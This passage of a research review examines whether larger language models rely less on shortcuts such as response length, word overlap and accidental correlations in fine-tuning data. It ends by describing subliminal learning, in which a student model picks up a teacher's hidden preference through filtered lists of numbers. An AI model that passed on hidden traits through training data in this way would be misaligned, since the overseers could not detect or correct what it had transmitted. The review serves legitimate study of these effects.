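This improved average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets by 6.4 points in a 2B model, 6.8 in a 4B model and 10.4 in the 8B model. If greater size had removed the shortcuts, the remedy should have helped the 8B model little. The 8B model may have gained more because it relied on shortcuts more, or because it was better able to use the image once training encouraged it to.

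### When a length correction changes other features

To measure the side effects of a length penalty, Lamparth and colleagues subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens when training their 3B model, with four runs at each setting. With the 8-point penalty rather than none, the average response fell from 204 to 170 tokens, expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Confidence also became a less reliable sign of correctness, as the chance that a correct answer had higher confidence than an incorrect one fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Agreement with users didn't change significantly.

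A short calculation shows how a penalty on one feature can increase another. Suppose the reward gives length a weight w₁ and confidence a weight w₂, with both features measured in standard deviations. Let ρ be their correlation in the reference model's responses. If the features follow a normal distribution, the exact solution to the RLHF objective shifts their averages by

length: (w₁ + ρw₂) / β

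confidence: (w₂ + ρw₁) / β

Hedging takes extra words, so suppose the correlation ρ between length and confidence is −0.5. With both reward weights at 0.5 and β at 1, length and confidence each rise by 0.25. If a penalty reduces the weight on length to zero, length falls by 0.25 and confidence rises by 0.5, twice as much as before, although the reward's weight on confidence hasn't changed. These numbers are invented, but Lamparth and colleagues likewise argue that penalising length discourages hedging, which reward models already score as a lack of confidence.

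*One Bias After Another* also retested a published correction that estimates the relation between reward and length across all prompts and subtracts it. The average size of the correlation across five reward models fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, all four recent models ended with a negative correlation on AlpacaEval. The correlation went from 0.09 to −0.23 in the 0.6B Qwen model and from 0.07 to −0.14 in the 8B one. The correction left the smaller model with the stronger negative correlation, so the apparent effect of model size can depend on whether and how developers have corrected for length.

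Lamparth and colleagues separately analysed 14,375 replies to people who had described personal conflicts and whom other readers had judged to be at fault. Replies endorsing the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore favour flattery in this setting, although they found no such change in their training experiment.

Length bias is a poor measure of reliance on simple features in general, because developers now correct for length specifically. A recent reward model can penalise length and still favour confident wording or text-only shortcuts. If a study of model size tracks only length, a better length correction could look like a general decline in reliance on simple features.

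### Comparisons of two or three sizes

Comparing two model sizes is enough to refute the claim that larger models always rely less on length, if the difference between them is larger than the variation between training runs. The 2.1-point difference in the Qwen padding test is too small to do this. In the same test, two reward models of the same size, both 8B and built on Llama 3.1, lost 7.5 points (Skywork's) and 25 points (the Allen Institute for AI's), a gap about eight times as large.

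Even with three sizes, the predicted order could easily arise by chance. If size had no effect and the models differed only because of random variation between training runs, two models would fall in the predicted order half the time, three would do so one time in six, and five would do so one time in 120.

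## Surface cues in reading and classification tasks as models grow

Reading and classification tasks can test reliance on simple features more directly than preference data can. Each question has a right answer, so researchers can choose test examples where a shortcut gives the wrong one and count how often a model follows it. In experiments from 2020 to 2023, larger models relied less on shortcuts in some settings and more in others. These results are now dated, since most of the models had well under a billion parameters and the largest had 13 billion. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 use larger models and study length itself.

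### Word overlap in inference, paraphrase and reading tasks

In natural language inference, a model classifies whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it or does neither. In the standard training set, MNLI, pairs that share many words are usually entailments, so a model can do well by counting shared words. The HANS test set contains pairs for which this fails. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyer" doesn't entail "The lawyer visited the doctors".

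In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) fine-tuned base and large versions of three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. The large versions have roughly three times as many parameters. They measured reliance on word overlap as accuracy on high-overlap pairs where this shortcut gives the right answer minus accuracy on those where it gives the wrong one. A model that always follows the shortcut scores 100. The results for HANS are medians over six training runs.

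| Model | Epochs | Accuracy, shortcut right | Accuracy, shortcut wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 1 | 97.3% | 3.6% | 93.7 |
| BERT large | 1 | 91.1% | 27.6% | 63.5 |
| BERT base | 6 | 62.0% | 43.5% | 18.5 |
| BERT large | 6 | 82.6% | 68.0% | 14.6 |
| RoBERTa base | 1 | 99.4% | 9.7% | 89.7 |
| RoBERTa large | 1 | 99.8% | 81.4% | 18.4 |
| RoBERTa base | 6 | 98.0% | 76.8% | 21.2 |
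| RoBERTa large | 6 | 99.6% | 92.4% | 7.2 |

(The paper gives the last difference as 4.2, but its two accuracies differ by 7.2.)

Larger models and longer training each reduced reliance on overlap, but ordinary test accuracy changed little. After one epoch, RoBERTa's accuracy on standard MNLI examples was 85.9% for the base model and 87.8% for the large one, while the difference on HANS fell from 89.7 for the base model to 18.4 for the large one.

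A model can have a small difference and still classify the sentences little better than chance. After six epochs, BERT base had a difference of only 18.5, but its two accuracies averaged 53%, where chance is 50%. It had largely stopped treating overlap as entailment without learning what to use instead. BERT large averaged 75%, so the benefit of size after long training is much clearer in accuracy than in the difference.

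Results on the other two tasks were less uniform. When ELECTRA had to decide whether a passage answered a question, the difference after one epoch was 37.1 for the base model and 18.1 for the large one, and longer training changed little. In paraphrase detection, a typical misleading pair is "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" The large model relied more on word overlap in two of four comparisons, but every model relied on it heavily, with differences between 51.7 and 84.4.

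Park and colleagues suspect that DPO learns length before more complex features, and the effect of longer training on inference tasks partly fits this. In both cases, models seem to learn the simple feature first. But further training on inference made models rely less on overlap, whereas further DPO training made answers longer without making them better.

### Using a weak model to find shortcuts

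If small models mainly learn shortcuts, their mistakes should show where the shortcuts are. In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) used this idea to train a more robust model. They first fine-tuned a BERT model with only 4 million parameters on MNLI. On HANS, it classified 99.8% of the entailments correctly but only 0.4% of the other pairs. BERT base, with 110 million parameters, classified 98.1% of the entailments and 26.7% of the other pairs correctly.

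They then examined 1,000 training examples on which the small model was confident and wrong. In 43% of them, it had predicted a contradiction and the second sentence contained a negation such as "not" or "never". In another 43%, it had predicted entailment and the two sentences shared at least five words. Other researchers had already identified both shortcuts by hand, but the small model learned them without any hints.

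Next, Sanh and colleagues froze the small model and trained BERT base in combination with it. For a choice between two labels, the loss is

−log σ( m + w )

where m is the main model's score for the right label and w is the weak model's. The size of each update to m is 1 − σ(m + w). If the main model is undecided, with m = 0, the update is 0.05 when the weak model is confidently right (w = 3), 0.5 when it is undecided and 0.95 when it is confidently wrong (w = −3). The main model therefore learns mostly from examples on which the shortcut fails. At test time it works alone.

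This raised BERT base's accuracy on the non-entailments in HANS from 26.7% to 56.4%. It also lowered accuracy on the entailments from 98.1% to 81.1%, and on ordinary MNLI examples from 84.5% to 81.4%.

*Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2020) describes a method that trains a small and a large model together. The training objective adds the loss of their combined prediction to 0.2 times the loss of the small model alone, which encourages the large model to leave simple patterns to the small one. An added constraint pushes the two models to use different information. The method assumes that accidental patterns in a dataset are simpler than patterns that generalise, which Clark and colleagues acknowledge isn't guaranteed.

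With a small model that largely ignored word order, accuracy on HANS rose from 61.0% to 64.4%. Accuracy rose more, from 57.7% to 68.4%, on questions about images in a test where the most common answer to each type of question differed from the one in training. When Clark and colleagues used two copies of the same model instead, the method consistently did badly, often worse than ordinary training. The copy meant to absorb the simple patterns had learned complex ones too.

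These results support the part of the capacity hypothesis that concerns model size. The methods seem to work because many of a low-capacity model's confident errors come from shortcuts. If those errors were just hard examples, concentrating on them would not correct a particular shortcut. But a low-capacity model can also learn part of the real task. When Clark and colleagues trained their small models alone and then froze them, as Sanh and colleagues had done, the main model always did badly, probably because the small models had learned far more than the shortcut.

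When Sanh and colleagues replaced the 4-million-parameter weak model with a 41-million-parameter one, the main model's accuracy rose to 97% on the non-entailments in HANS but fell to 3% on the entailments and 28% on MNLI. The larger weak model had learned much of the real task, so the main model learned to avoid correct answers along with the shortcut.

The other complication is that too little data can have much the same effect as too few parameters. In a parallel study, Utama and colleagues (2020) used BERT base itself as the weak model but trained it on only 2,000 examples. The resulting main model had 55.2% accuracy on the non-entailments, almost the same as Sanh and colleagues' 56.4%. Neither method limited how far the weak model could move from its starting point, so this evidence doesn't extend to a small KL budget.

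### Larger image classifiers that memorise exceptions

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found the opposite effect of size in image classification. They used two datasets. Waterbirds shows most water birds on water and most land birds on land. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a celebrity in a photograph has blonde hair, which is much rarer among the men. They divided each dataset into four groups, such as water birds on land, and recorded the error rate in the worst group. During training, they gave each group the same total weight, so a few hundred exceptions counted as much as thousands of typical images.

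On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, while wide networks that fitted the training data perfectly had errors above 60%. On Waterbirds, the best model had 90 features and a worst-group error of 26.6%, while models large enough to fit every training image had errors of at least 42.4%. Average error fell with size on both datasets, so anyone checking only that usual measure would have missed the problem.

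Their explanation is memorisation. Suppose a dataset has 100 images of birds. The background gives the right label for 90 of them, and the shape of the bird gives the right label for 80, equally often in every group. If each group has equal weight, a rule based on background has an error of 50%, because it fails on both groups where the background doesn't match the bird. A rule based on shape has an error of 20%, so a small model that can't memorise images will use shape. A large model can reach zero error with either rule by memorising the images the rule gets wrong. If it tends towards the solution that needs the least memorising, it will use the background and memorise 10 images instead of 20. It will then fail on new images of water birds on land.

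Simulations supported this account. The worst-group error was 28.5% for the best small model and about 55% for very large ones when 90% of examples were in the majority groups and the spurious feature was much less noisy than the real one. Larger models did no worse than small ones when the groups were equal in size or the spurious feature carried no information.

Sagawa and colleagues also found that stronger regularisation reduced worst-group error in the large models. If this also held in preference training, a tight constraint would weaken reliance on simple features, contrary to the second half of the capacity hypothesis. However, they used image classifiers and penalised the size of the weights, which is quite different from a KL penalty on a language model's output.

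### Shortcuts in the prompt

A model can also pick up a shortcut from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) gave models four labelled examples, mostly reviews marked as positive or negative. They added a meaningless trigger (a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut.") to the examples with one label, then added the same trigger to test texts with the other label and measured how far accuracy fell.

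They report that larger models lose more accuracy, but their figures only partly support this. The table gives the average loss in accuracy over four datasets for OPT, a family of models Meta released in 2022.

| OPT model | Points lost with the word | Points lost with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 8.8 | 29.6 |
| 2.7B | 5.4 | 30.9 |
| 6.7B | 9.4 | 29.5 |
| 13B | 18.9 | 32.9 |

The effect of size is small with the sentence, and nearly all of the effect with the word comes from the 13B model. Tang and colleagues also compared two sizes of the older GPT-2. The word barely affected the smaller one, but its accuracy on reviews was already about 50%, roughly chance, so it could not fall much further.

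Tang and colleagues' results on a second task, extracting the names of film directors from questions, suggest that larger models are not more vulnerable, although the researchers again say they are. With a word as the trigger, the performance loss fell from 15.6 points in the 1.3B model to 6.6 in the 13B model.

The more recent *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* tested length as the shortcut and found no consistent effect of model size in OPT models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. The prompts took the examples for one label from the longest texts in the dataset and those for the other from the shortest. Accuracy then fell on test texts whose length didn't match the examples for their label. The bias generally appeared at about eight examples and usually grew with more. On HANS, an average length difference of about three tokens between the two labels was enough to produce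 the bias.

The same technique can work against a bias. After the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 200 examples in which length was linked to the label, prompts with the opposite link countered what the model had learned. A model's reliance on length therefore depends partly on its prompt, so a measurement made with one kind of prompt may not hold for another.

### Option length in multiple-choice questions

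The clearest recent evidence that larger models rely less on length comes from Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length, Problem Types, and Irrelevant Noun Replacements*. They used MMLU, a test with four-option questions in 57 subjects, and had GPT-4o lengthen the options without adding hints. They lengthened only the right option in one condition and only one wrong option in another. For example, a right answer of "Paris" might become "Paris, a city renowned for its art, fashion, and cuisine".

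The paper's abstract reports that Qwen 2.5 1.5B's score rises from 60 to 89 and drops from 89 to 36, but both changes start from 60.3%. The last two columns below, calculated from the published scores, show the net gain as a share of the questions a model originally got wrong and the net loss as a share of those it originally got right.

| Model | Original | Right option longer | One wrong option longer | Errors corrected | Right answers lost |
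|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 60.3% | 89.0% | 36.3% | 72% | 40% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 73.7% | 90.1% | 55.6% | 62% | 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 85.4% | 94.1% | 75.6% | 60% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.5% | 85.6% | 53.6% | 58% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.8% | 93.6% | 70.6% | 70% | 10% |
| GPT-4o mini | 76.5% | 87.2% | 70.6% | 46% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 85.2% | 89.7% | 83.3% | 30% | 2% |

The gap between the two altered conditions shrinks as models get larger, from 52.7 points to 34.5 and then 18.5 in the Qwen family, and from 32.0 to 23.0 in the Llama family. OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of its two models.

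The last two columns suggest that large models may be less affected mainly because they know more of the answers, and that they still rely on length when they don't. A long wrong option rarely distracts a large model from an answer it would otherwise get right. But on questions it would otherwise get wrong, a large open model benefits from a longer right option about as much as a small one does, and the 70B Llama model benefits more than the 8B one. This comparison is rough, since the questions large models get wrong are probably harder than those small models get wrong.

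The test also has weaknesses. GPT-4o had access to the correct answer while rewriting the options, so its rewrites may contain unintended hints, although a manual check of 100 examples found a problem in only one. Models may also favour whichever option stands out. When Zhao and colleagues lengthened all three wrong options, the score of Llama 3.1 70B rose from 78.8% to 82.4%, whereas a pure preference for length would have lowered it. The score apparently rose because the correct option was now the only short one.

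### Larger models that write too much

A model can write long answers without favouring long text when it judges, and model size seems to affect these two tendencies differently. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) tested 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. Larger models did better on 715 problems, but on 115 (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters beat those with at least 70 billion by an average of 28.4 points. On those 115 problems, the large models' responses averaged 202 tokens, compared with 127 for the small models.

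To find out whether the extra text caused the errors, Hakim gave the 115 problems to three small and four large models with an instruction to be brief, such as a limit of 50 words for mathematics. The large models' median response fell from 197 tokens to 78, and their accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%. The small models' accuracy fell 3.1 points from 84.4%. In grade-school mathematics, the small models led by 13.1 points without the instruction, but the large models led by 7.7 points with it. Brevity didn't help in a reading test with yes-or-no questions, where the small models' lead grew slightly from 23.5 points to 24.3.

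The average gain probably overstates the harm done by long answers. Hakim selected the problems because large models did badly on them with the standard prompt, so almost any change of prompt might have improved their scores. The reading test is some evidence against this explanation, since a new prompt didn't narrow the gap there. A better control would reword the prompt without limiting the length of the answer. Hakim also chose the large models partly because they tended to overelaborate, and describes the reduction in the gap as an upper bound.

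Hakim suggests that preference training may be the cause. If raters reward thoroughness, a larger model may be better at learning to provide it. This differs from the idea that limited capacity makes a model extrapolate on length, but both could be true. A large model might learn to write long answers because it has the skill to fill them, yet depend less on length when it scores someone else's text. The experiment tests neither explanation because it compares finished models without varying their training.

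### Pretraining, counterexamples and prompting

The harm from size that Sagawa and colleagues found depends on how they trained their models. When they didn't give extra weight to the rare groups, worst-group error was high at every size. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) tested several types of network trained in this ordinary way, and larger models never did noticeably worse on the rare groups. Larger pretrained models did better on both Waterbirds and MNLI. On Waterbirds, a 152-layer network's worst-group error was about 18% lower than an 18-layer network's. Size made little difference among models trained from scratch.

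Whether extra capacity helps may depend on pretraining. A larger pretrained model has usually learned more useful features before fine-tuning begins. By contrast, Sagawa and colleagues enlarged their Waterbirds models by adding random combinations of features from a fixed network, which gave the models more capacity to memorise but no new information about birds.

Bandel and colleagues looked for this advantage in language models before any fine-tuning. They sorted 3,000 unseen sentences by the probability that an ensemble of language models assigned them, then measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The large versions of BERT and RoBERTa had perplexities only 4% and 8% lower than the base versions on probable sentences, but 15% and 33% lower on improbable ones. The larger models had learned more about unusual text, which may help them learn from the rare examples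 that contradict a shortcut.

Fewer than 0.1% of MNLI's training examples (at most about 430 of 433,000) contradict the word-overlap shortcut. According to Bandel and colleagues, Tu and colleagues (2020) had already found that larger models generalise better from these few examples. A model can learn a rule from them if it has suitable features. Otherwise, it can only memorise them or get them wrong.

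The choice of measure matters here too. In tests on MNLI, *AGRO* (2022), a paper on improving accuracy in groups where models often fail, found that larger models did better both on average and in the worst group, but the gap between the two didn't change. Measured by that gap, larger models relied on the shortcut as much as smaller ones did, even though their worst-group accuracy was higher.

In Tang and colleagues' prompts, no example contradicted the trigger. It predicted the label as well as the meaning of the review did, so a model that is better at learning from examples could also be better at learning the shortcut. In a large fine-tuning dataset, by contrast, even a strong shortcut usually fails on some examples.

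Preference data contains far more counterexamples than MNLI, because raters often choose the shorter answer. If this account is right, a larger pretrained model should learn from those choices that length isn't what matters. This prediction agrees with the higher R² that Rafailov and colleagues found in their 1B model. Researchers could test the account by training models of several sizes on two sets of pairs, one with a normal mixture of lengths and one in which the chosen answer is always longer. Larger models should rely less on length after training on the first set, but not necessarily after training on the second. Lu and colleagues trained on pairs of the second kind, but with only one model, which had 13B parameters.

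## Learned correlations in models from 1 to 405 billion parameters

If larger models avoid shortcuts by learning from counterexamples, size should help less when the training data contains none. Researchers recently tested this case in models of up to 32 billion parameters, using pairs of features that always occur together. Researchers have also compared the accidental correlations that models of up to 405 billion parameters learned from ordinary fine-tuning data. The largest of these models is almost sixty times the size of the largest Pythia model in the length regression. Larger models learned these correlations too, and none of the experiments showed a large and consistent benefit from size.

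### Two features that always occur together

In August 2026, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied which of two features a model learns when the two always occur together in the training data. For example, a developer might want a model to distinguish code from prose, but every code passage in the training data is in Spanish and every prose passage is in English.

| | Code | Prose |
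|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Training, label X | Test |
| English | Test | Training, label Y |

A model can get every training label right by detecting either code or Spanish. The two rules give opposite labels for Spanish prose and English code, so the model's answers on those passages show which rule it learned. In the experiment, the fine-tuned model sorted the test passages by language.

They repeated the test with 37 features. Some run through a whole passage, such as language or formal style. Others are single marks, such as a planted emoji, and a few concern content, such as whether the passage makes a false claim. The features gave 663 usable pairs. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on each pair twice, the second time with the combinations swapped, so that English code had one label and Spanish prose the other.

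The results don't show how length would rank, because it was not among the 37 features. The researchers matched the lengths of the test passages but not those of the training passages, so length could have been an unplanned third cue. It seems to have mattered little, since differences in length predicted the winning feature only 53% of the time.

### A rating for each feature

For each pair of features A and B, the test produces a margin D(A, B). This is the model's log-odds for the label that A implies over the label that B implies, averaged over the two groups of test passages. The logistic function turns log-odds into a probability, as it does with a gap between rewards. A positive margin means that the model follows A.

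They then gave each feature a single number s, its *feature strength*, chosen so that

D(A, B) ≈ s(A) − s(B)

This works like a chess rating and, as in the Bradley-Terry model, only the gaps matter.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives Spanish prose the label for Spanish with log-odds of 5 (a probability of 99.3%) and English code the label for English with log-odds of 3 (95.3%). The margin of language over code is the average, 4. If code beats hedging by 2, ratings of 7 for language, 3 for code and 1 for hedging fit both results and imply that language will beat hedging by 6. If the measured margin is 7, no set of ratings fits all three results. The least-squares solution has gaps of 4.33, 2.33 and 6.67, each a third of a point from the measured margin.

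To test the ratings, the researchers left out one pair at a time and predicted its result from the others. For fine-tuned models, they predicted the winning feature correctly in 92.4% of pairs, and the predicted margins had an R² of 0.74. When feature A beat feature B and B beat feature C, A also beat C 98.4% of the time.

Language and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features. Lying, sycophancy and harmful advice were among the weakest. In one test that set emotional tone against lying, the fine-tuned model confidently gave the "not emotional" label to a passage in which every sentence was false. When two features had similar strengths, about 40% of training runs ended with a model that gave nearly every passage the same label, and retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model relied on.

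### What makes a feature strong

The researchers also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal vectors without changing its weights. For these, a short calculation explains most of the ranking. Represent each passage by the average of its internal vectors, measured from a common midpoint. Suppose Spanish moves this average by a and English by −a, while code moves it by b and prose by −b. The two training groups then lie at a + b and −a − b, so a probe trained to separate them scores passages along the direction a + b. Spanish prose lies at a − b, and its score is

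(a + b) · (a − b) = |a|² − |b|²

The score is positive, and the probe follows language, whenever language shifts the average further than code does. If language shifts it by 3 and code by 2, the score is 3² − 2² = 5. Im and Li's analysis of DPO similarly gives priority to behaviours whose average vectors are far apart.

Fine-tuning followed this rule less closely. The rank correlation between a feature's strength in fine-tuning and its effect on the average vector was 0.63. It rose to 0.85 when the researchers used only the vector at the last token before the model's answer. A feature's strength is therefore different from how easy it is to compute. A program can find a planted emoji as easily as it can count words, but a single emoji moves the average vector of a long passage very little.

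In smaller checks with an earlier set of 21 features, DPO produced the same winners as supervised fine-tuning in well-separated pairs. Reward models also followed the ranking when a style always accompanied the better response. Quality and length might compete similarly in preference data, except that preference data includes many pairs in which the shorter response won.

### The same ranking in larger models

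The researchers compared Qwen3-1.7B with four larger models on 100 pairs to see whether the ranking depends on the model. For fine-tuning, the rank correlation was 0.92 with Qwen3-8B, 0.87 with OLMo-2-7B, 0.86 with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.82 with Qwen3-32B. Agreement was lowest for the largest model, but the confidence intervals are wide. The write-up is inconsistent about whether this comparison used all 37 features or the earlier 21.

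Models of different sizes can rank features in the same order but rely on them to different degrees. Suppose a small model has strengths of 10 for language, 6 for code and 1 for lying, while a large model has 5, 4 and 3. The order is the same, so the rank correlation is 1. But the margin of language over lying falls from 9 to 2, so the probability that the model follows language falls from more than 99.9% to 88%. The margins also depend on how confident a model becomes during fine-tuning. Doubling all of a model's log-odds would double every margin without changing any of the labels it chooses.

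Some evidence suggests that the gaps do change. In Qwen3.6-27B, all the safety-related features gained strength under fine-tuning. The gain was large for harmful advice and smaller for the others, most of which stayed near the bottom. Naming the intended feature in the prompt also worked well at this size, even for lying, where it had not worked well in the small model. A larger model may represent such features better, as the capacity hypothesis suggests. But Qwen3.6 is also a newer generation than Qwen3, so size isn't the only difference.

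The ratings describe what a model prefers when the data gives no reason to choose. When the data includes counterexamples, the model's ability to learn from them also matters. The researchers added counterexamples to the training data, such as English code with the label for code, and found that their number mattered more than their share of the data. When they added a whole third group, the model classified the fourth group correctly in 69% of pairs, but it usually failed when the intended feature was weaker by more than about 12.7. Repeating this test at several sizes would show whether larger models need fewer counterexamples, as Bandel and colleagues' results on word overlap suggest. Preference data already contains many counterexamples, so if their number matters most, a lack of them can't easily explain length bias.

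An AI system ran most of the study's experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers rate the work as slightly less rigorous than a midway progress report in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They estimate that the overall account has about an 80% chance of being right, but think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong. The biggest concern is the passages, which language models wrote and labelled and the researchers only spot-checked.

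### Grammatical patterns as a cue

A separate experiment without counterexamples compares model sizes more directly. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters to complete facts from Wikipedia. Each type of fact, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a work, had its own grammatical pattern (a fixed sequence of parts of speech). The researchers then tested the models on the same facts in three forms: the trained pattern, a paraphrase with a different structure, and the pattern of another type of fact.

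| OLMo 2 Instruct | Trained pattern | Paraphrase | Another type's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 93% | 53% | 42% |
| 7B | 92% | 75% | 51% |
| 13B | 94% | 84% | 40% |

When a prompt used a grammatical pattern that the models had learned to link with a different type of fact, accuracy fell by 51 points for the 1B model, 41 for the 7B and 54 for the 13B. Shaib and colleagues conclude that size does not reduce reliance on grammar. However, the drop from paraphrasing the prompt shrank with size, from 40 points for the 1B model to 17 for the 7B and 10 for the 13B. The larger models apparently handled new patterns better, but a pattern linked with a different type of fact still led them to wrong answers.

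The drop when prompts used another type's pattern is also hard to interpret as an error. To avoid giving hints, the researchers wrote every prompt as a vague association between two things. A prompt that links Paris to a blank in the pattern used for genres doesn't specify that the answer should be a country, so a model that fails to answer "France" hasn't clearly made a mistake. The pattern was almost the only information about which answer the researchers wanted, so a model of any size would have had to use it.

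### Accidental links in fine-tuning data

Correlations in fine-tuning data are usually unintended. They can arise because developers combine many separate datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes two tools for finding them.

SURF searches for prompts that cause a particular failure, using a written description of the failure, such as wrongly contradicting the user, and a list of prompt attributes, such as "the query is in Russian". In each round it draws up to five attributes at a time, has a language model write a prompt that combines them, and has another model score each response from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails. It saves the prompts that caused the worst failures and, for the next round, weights each attribute by the sum of the scores of the saved prompts that used it. An attribute used in saved prompts scoring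 90 and 70 is therefore twice as likely to be drawn as one used only in a saved prompt scoring 80.

When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. It made the same kind of mistake on most small sums.

TURF searches the training data for the source of a model's failure. It takes the attribute that made the response a failure, finds the 1,000 most similar attributes among the training responses, and counts the kinds of prompt those responses answered. Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, sometimes answered formally worded questions about language with code. For this failure, the training prompt used formal and elaborate vocabulary in 831 of the 1,000 matches. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses come from a single coding dataset.

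Counts like these only suggest a cause, so Murray and colleagues also retrained models on altered data. About 250 training examples had taught Tülu 3 to reject false claims about inventions, for example that James Watt invented the airplane. The model also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing some of these examples, or adding examples that confirmed true inventions, made such denials less common.

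### Tülu 3 at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters

Tülu 3 comes in three sizes, all built on Llama 3.1 and fine-tuned on the same supervised data. To compare them, Murray and colleagues added a suspected cue to a set of prompts and measured how much more often the linked behaviour appeared:

steered score = rate with the cue − rate without the cue

If 20% of answers are short when the questions are in English and 80% are short when the same questions are in Malay, the score is 60 points. This tests causal reliance, although the change doesn't always isolate one feature. Translating a question, for example, alters many.

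Three learned correlations were measured at each model size. In the first, the cue was a question in Malay or Indonesian and the learned behaviour was a short answer. In the second, the phrase "Write a Python function" led the model to give code without an introductory sentence. In the third, which involved mathematics, a backstory about a character led to a particular solution format.

Models of all three sizes had clearly learned the correlations. Murray and colleagues describe the 8B model as the most consistently overfit to them, which agrees with the capacity hypothesis, but they saw no obvious pattern across the three sizes. They conclude that scale has little effect on how models learn such correlations.

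The 8B model's position may partly reflect how the researchers chose the links. They used that model as their main test case, and a link that stands out in one model will tend to look weaker in others, even if the models are equally prone to such links overall. A fairer comparison would search for links in each model separately, then test all of them at every size. Later training could also have affected the final models differently. In the 8B model, DPO and reinforcement learning strengthened some links and weakened others, and Murray and colleagues couldn't predict which.

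SURF's results for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models also vary by behaviour. Of the prompts SURF returned when searching for wrong contradictions, 52% produced one in Haiku, 39% in Sonnet and 9% in Opus. In the search for unnecessary code, the figures were 28%, 15% and 32%. Anthropic hasn't published the models' sizes. Because SURF deliberately searched for failures, the percentages don't measure how often users would see them.

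### The strength of the correlation and the training method

The strength of a correlation in the data and the training method can matter more than size. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) varied all three in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*. They built nine training sets with an artificial pattern in either 10% or 90% of the examples. They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on each set, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT), DPO or KTO, a related method that learns from responses marked individually as good or bad. The table gives the 8B model's accuracy on ordinary test questions for five of the sets, with the pattern in 10% and then 90% of the training data.

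| Pattern in the training data | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: right answers lie between 1 and 5 | 51.0% → 62.6% | 80.2% → 79.6% | 81.0% → 75.2% |
| Maths: right answers contain certain common words | 53.0% → 51.2% | 79.2% → 79.4% | 81.2% → 81.6% |
| Reading: right answers contain a date | 42.8% → 43.4% | 31.1% → 31.2% | 30.3% → 32.6% |
| Reading: right answers come from late in the passage | 43.0% → 30.7% | 30.1% → 29.5% | 29.3% → 28.3% |
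| Reading: the chosen response is always "no answer" | 48.2% → 13.3% | 31.3% → 25.0% | 29.7% → 6.9% |

Making the pattern nine times as common often changed very little. The large losses came when the preferred response was always "no answer", which teaches a model to decline questions it could have answered. SFT also lost 12 points when the right answers came from late in the passage, while DPO and KTO lost about 1 point each.

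DPO may seem the most robust of the three methods only because it changed the model less. It made one pass through the data, while SFT made three at nearly seven times the learning rate. With the pattern in 10% of the data, DPO's accuracy was between 30% and 32% on all the reading sets, so the choice of training data seemed to make little difference. Shuieh and colleagues evaluated only trained models, so there is no starting accuracy to compare with.

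Accuracy is also an indirect measure of reliance on learned correlations. A model that had learned to insert a date into every answer could keep the same accuracy as long as the rest of each answer was right. Counting the unnecessary dates would have measured this reliance directly.

The effect of size depended on the training method. On the "no answer" data, raising the share from 10% to 90% lowered the 70B model's score by 40.2 points under SFT, compared with 34.9 for the 8B model and 32.0 for the 3B model. Under KTO, the drops were 2.9 points for the 70B model, 22.8 for the 8B model and 6.3 for the 3B model. Each figure comes from one training run. Shuieh and colleagues think larger models may be more robust overall but call the evidence inconclusive.

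## Low-rank updates and penalties that strengthen a hidden bias

The capacity hypothesis also covers models that have little freedom to change during training, whatever their size. Some of the most detailed recent evidence on such constraints comes from Feng and colleagues, who studied how a language model comes to prefer cats after training only on lists of numbers. They tested whether regularisation would prevent this preference and found that it usually strengthened it. After training on the same 25,800 examples, a fully fine-tuned model named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, while a model limited to rank-1 LoRA updates did so 87% of the time.

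### How lists of numbers pass on a preference

Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. In Feng and colleagues' version, the "teacher" is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) telling it that it loves cats. The teacher continues short lists of random numbers, and a filter discards any completion that contains anything other than numbers. A "student", which starts as a copy of the same model but never sees the instruction about cats, learns by supervised fine-tuning to reproduce the teacher's numbers. The researchers then ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different phrasings.

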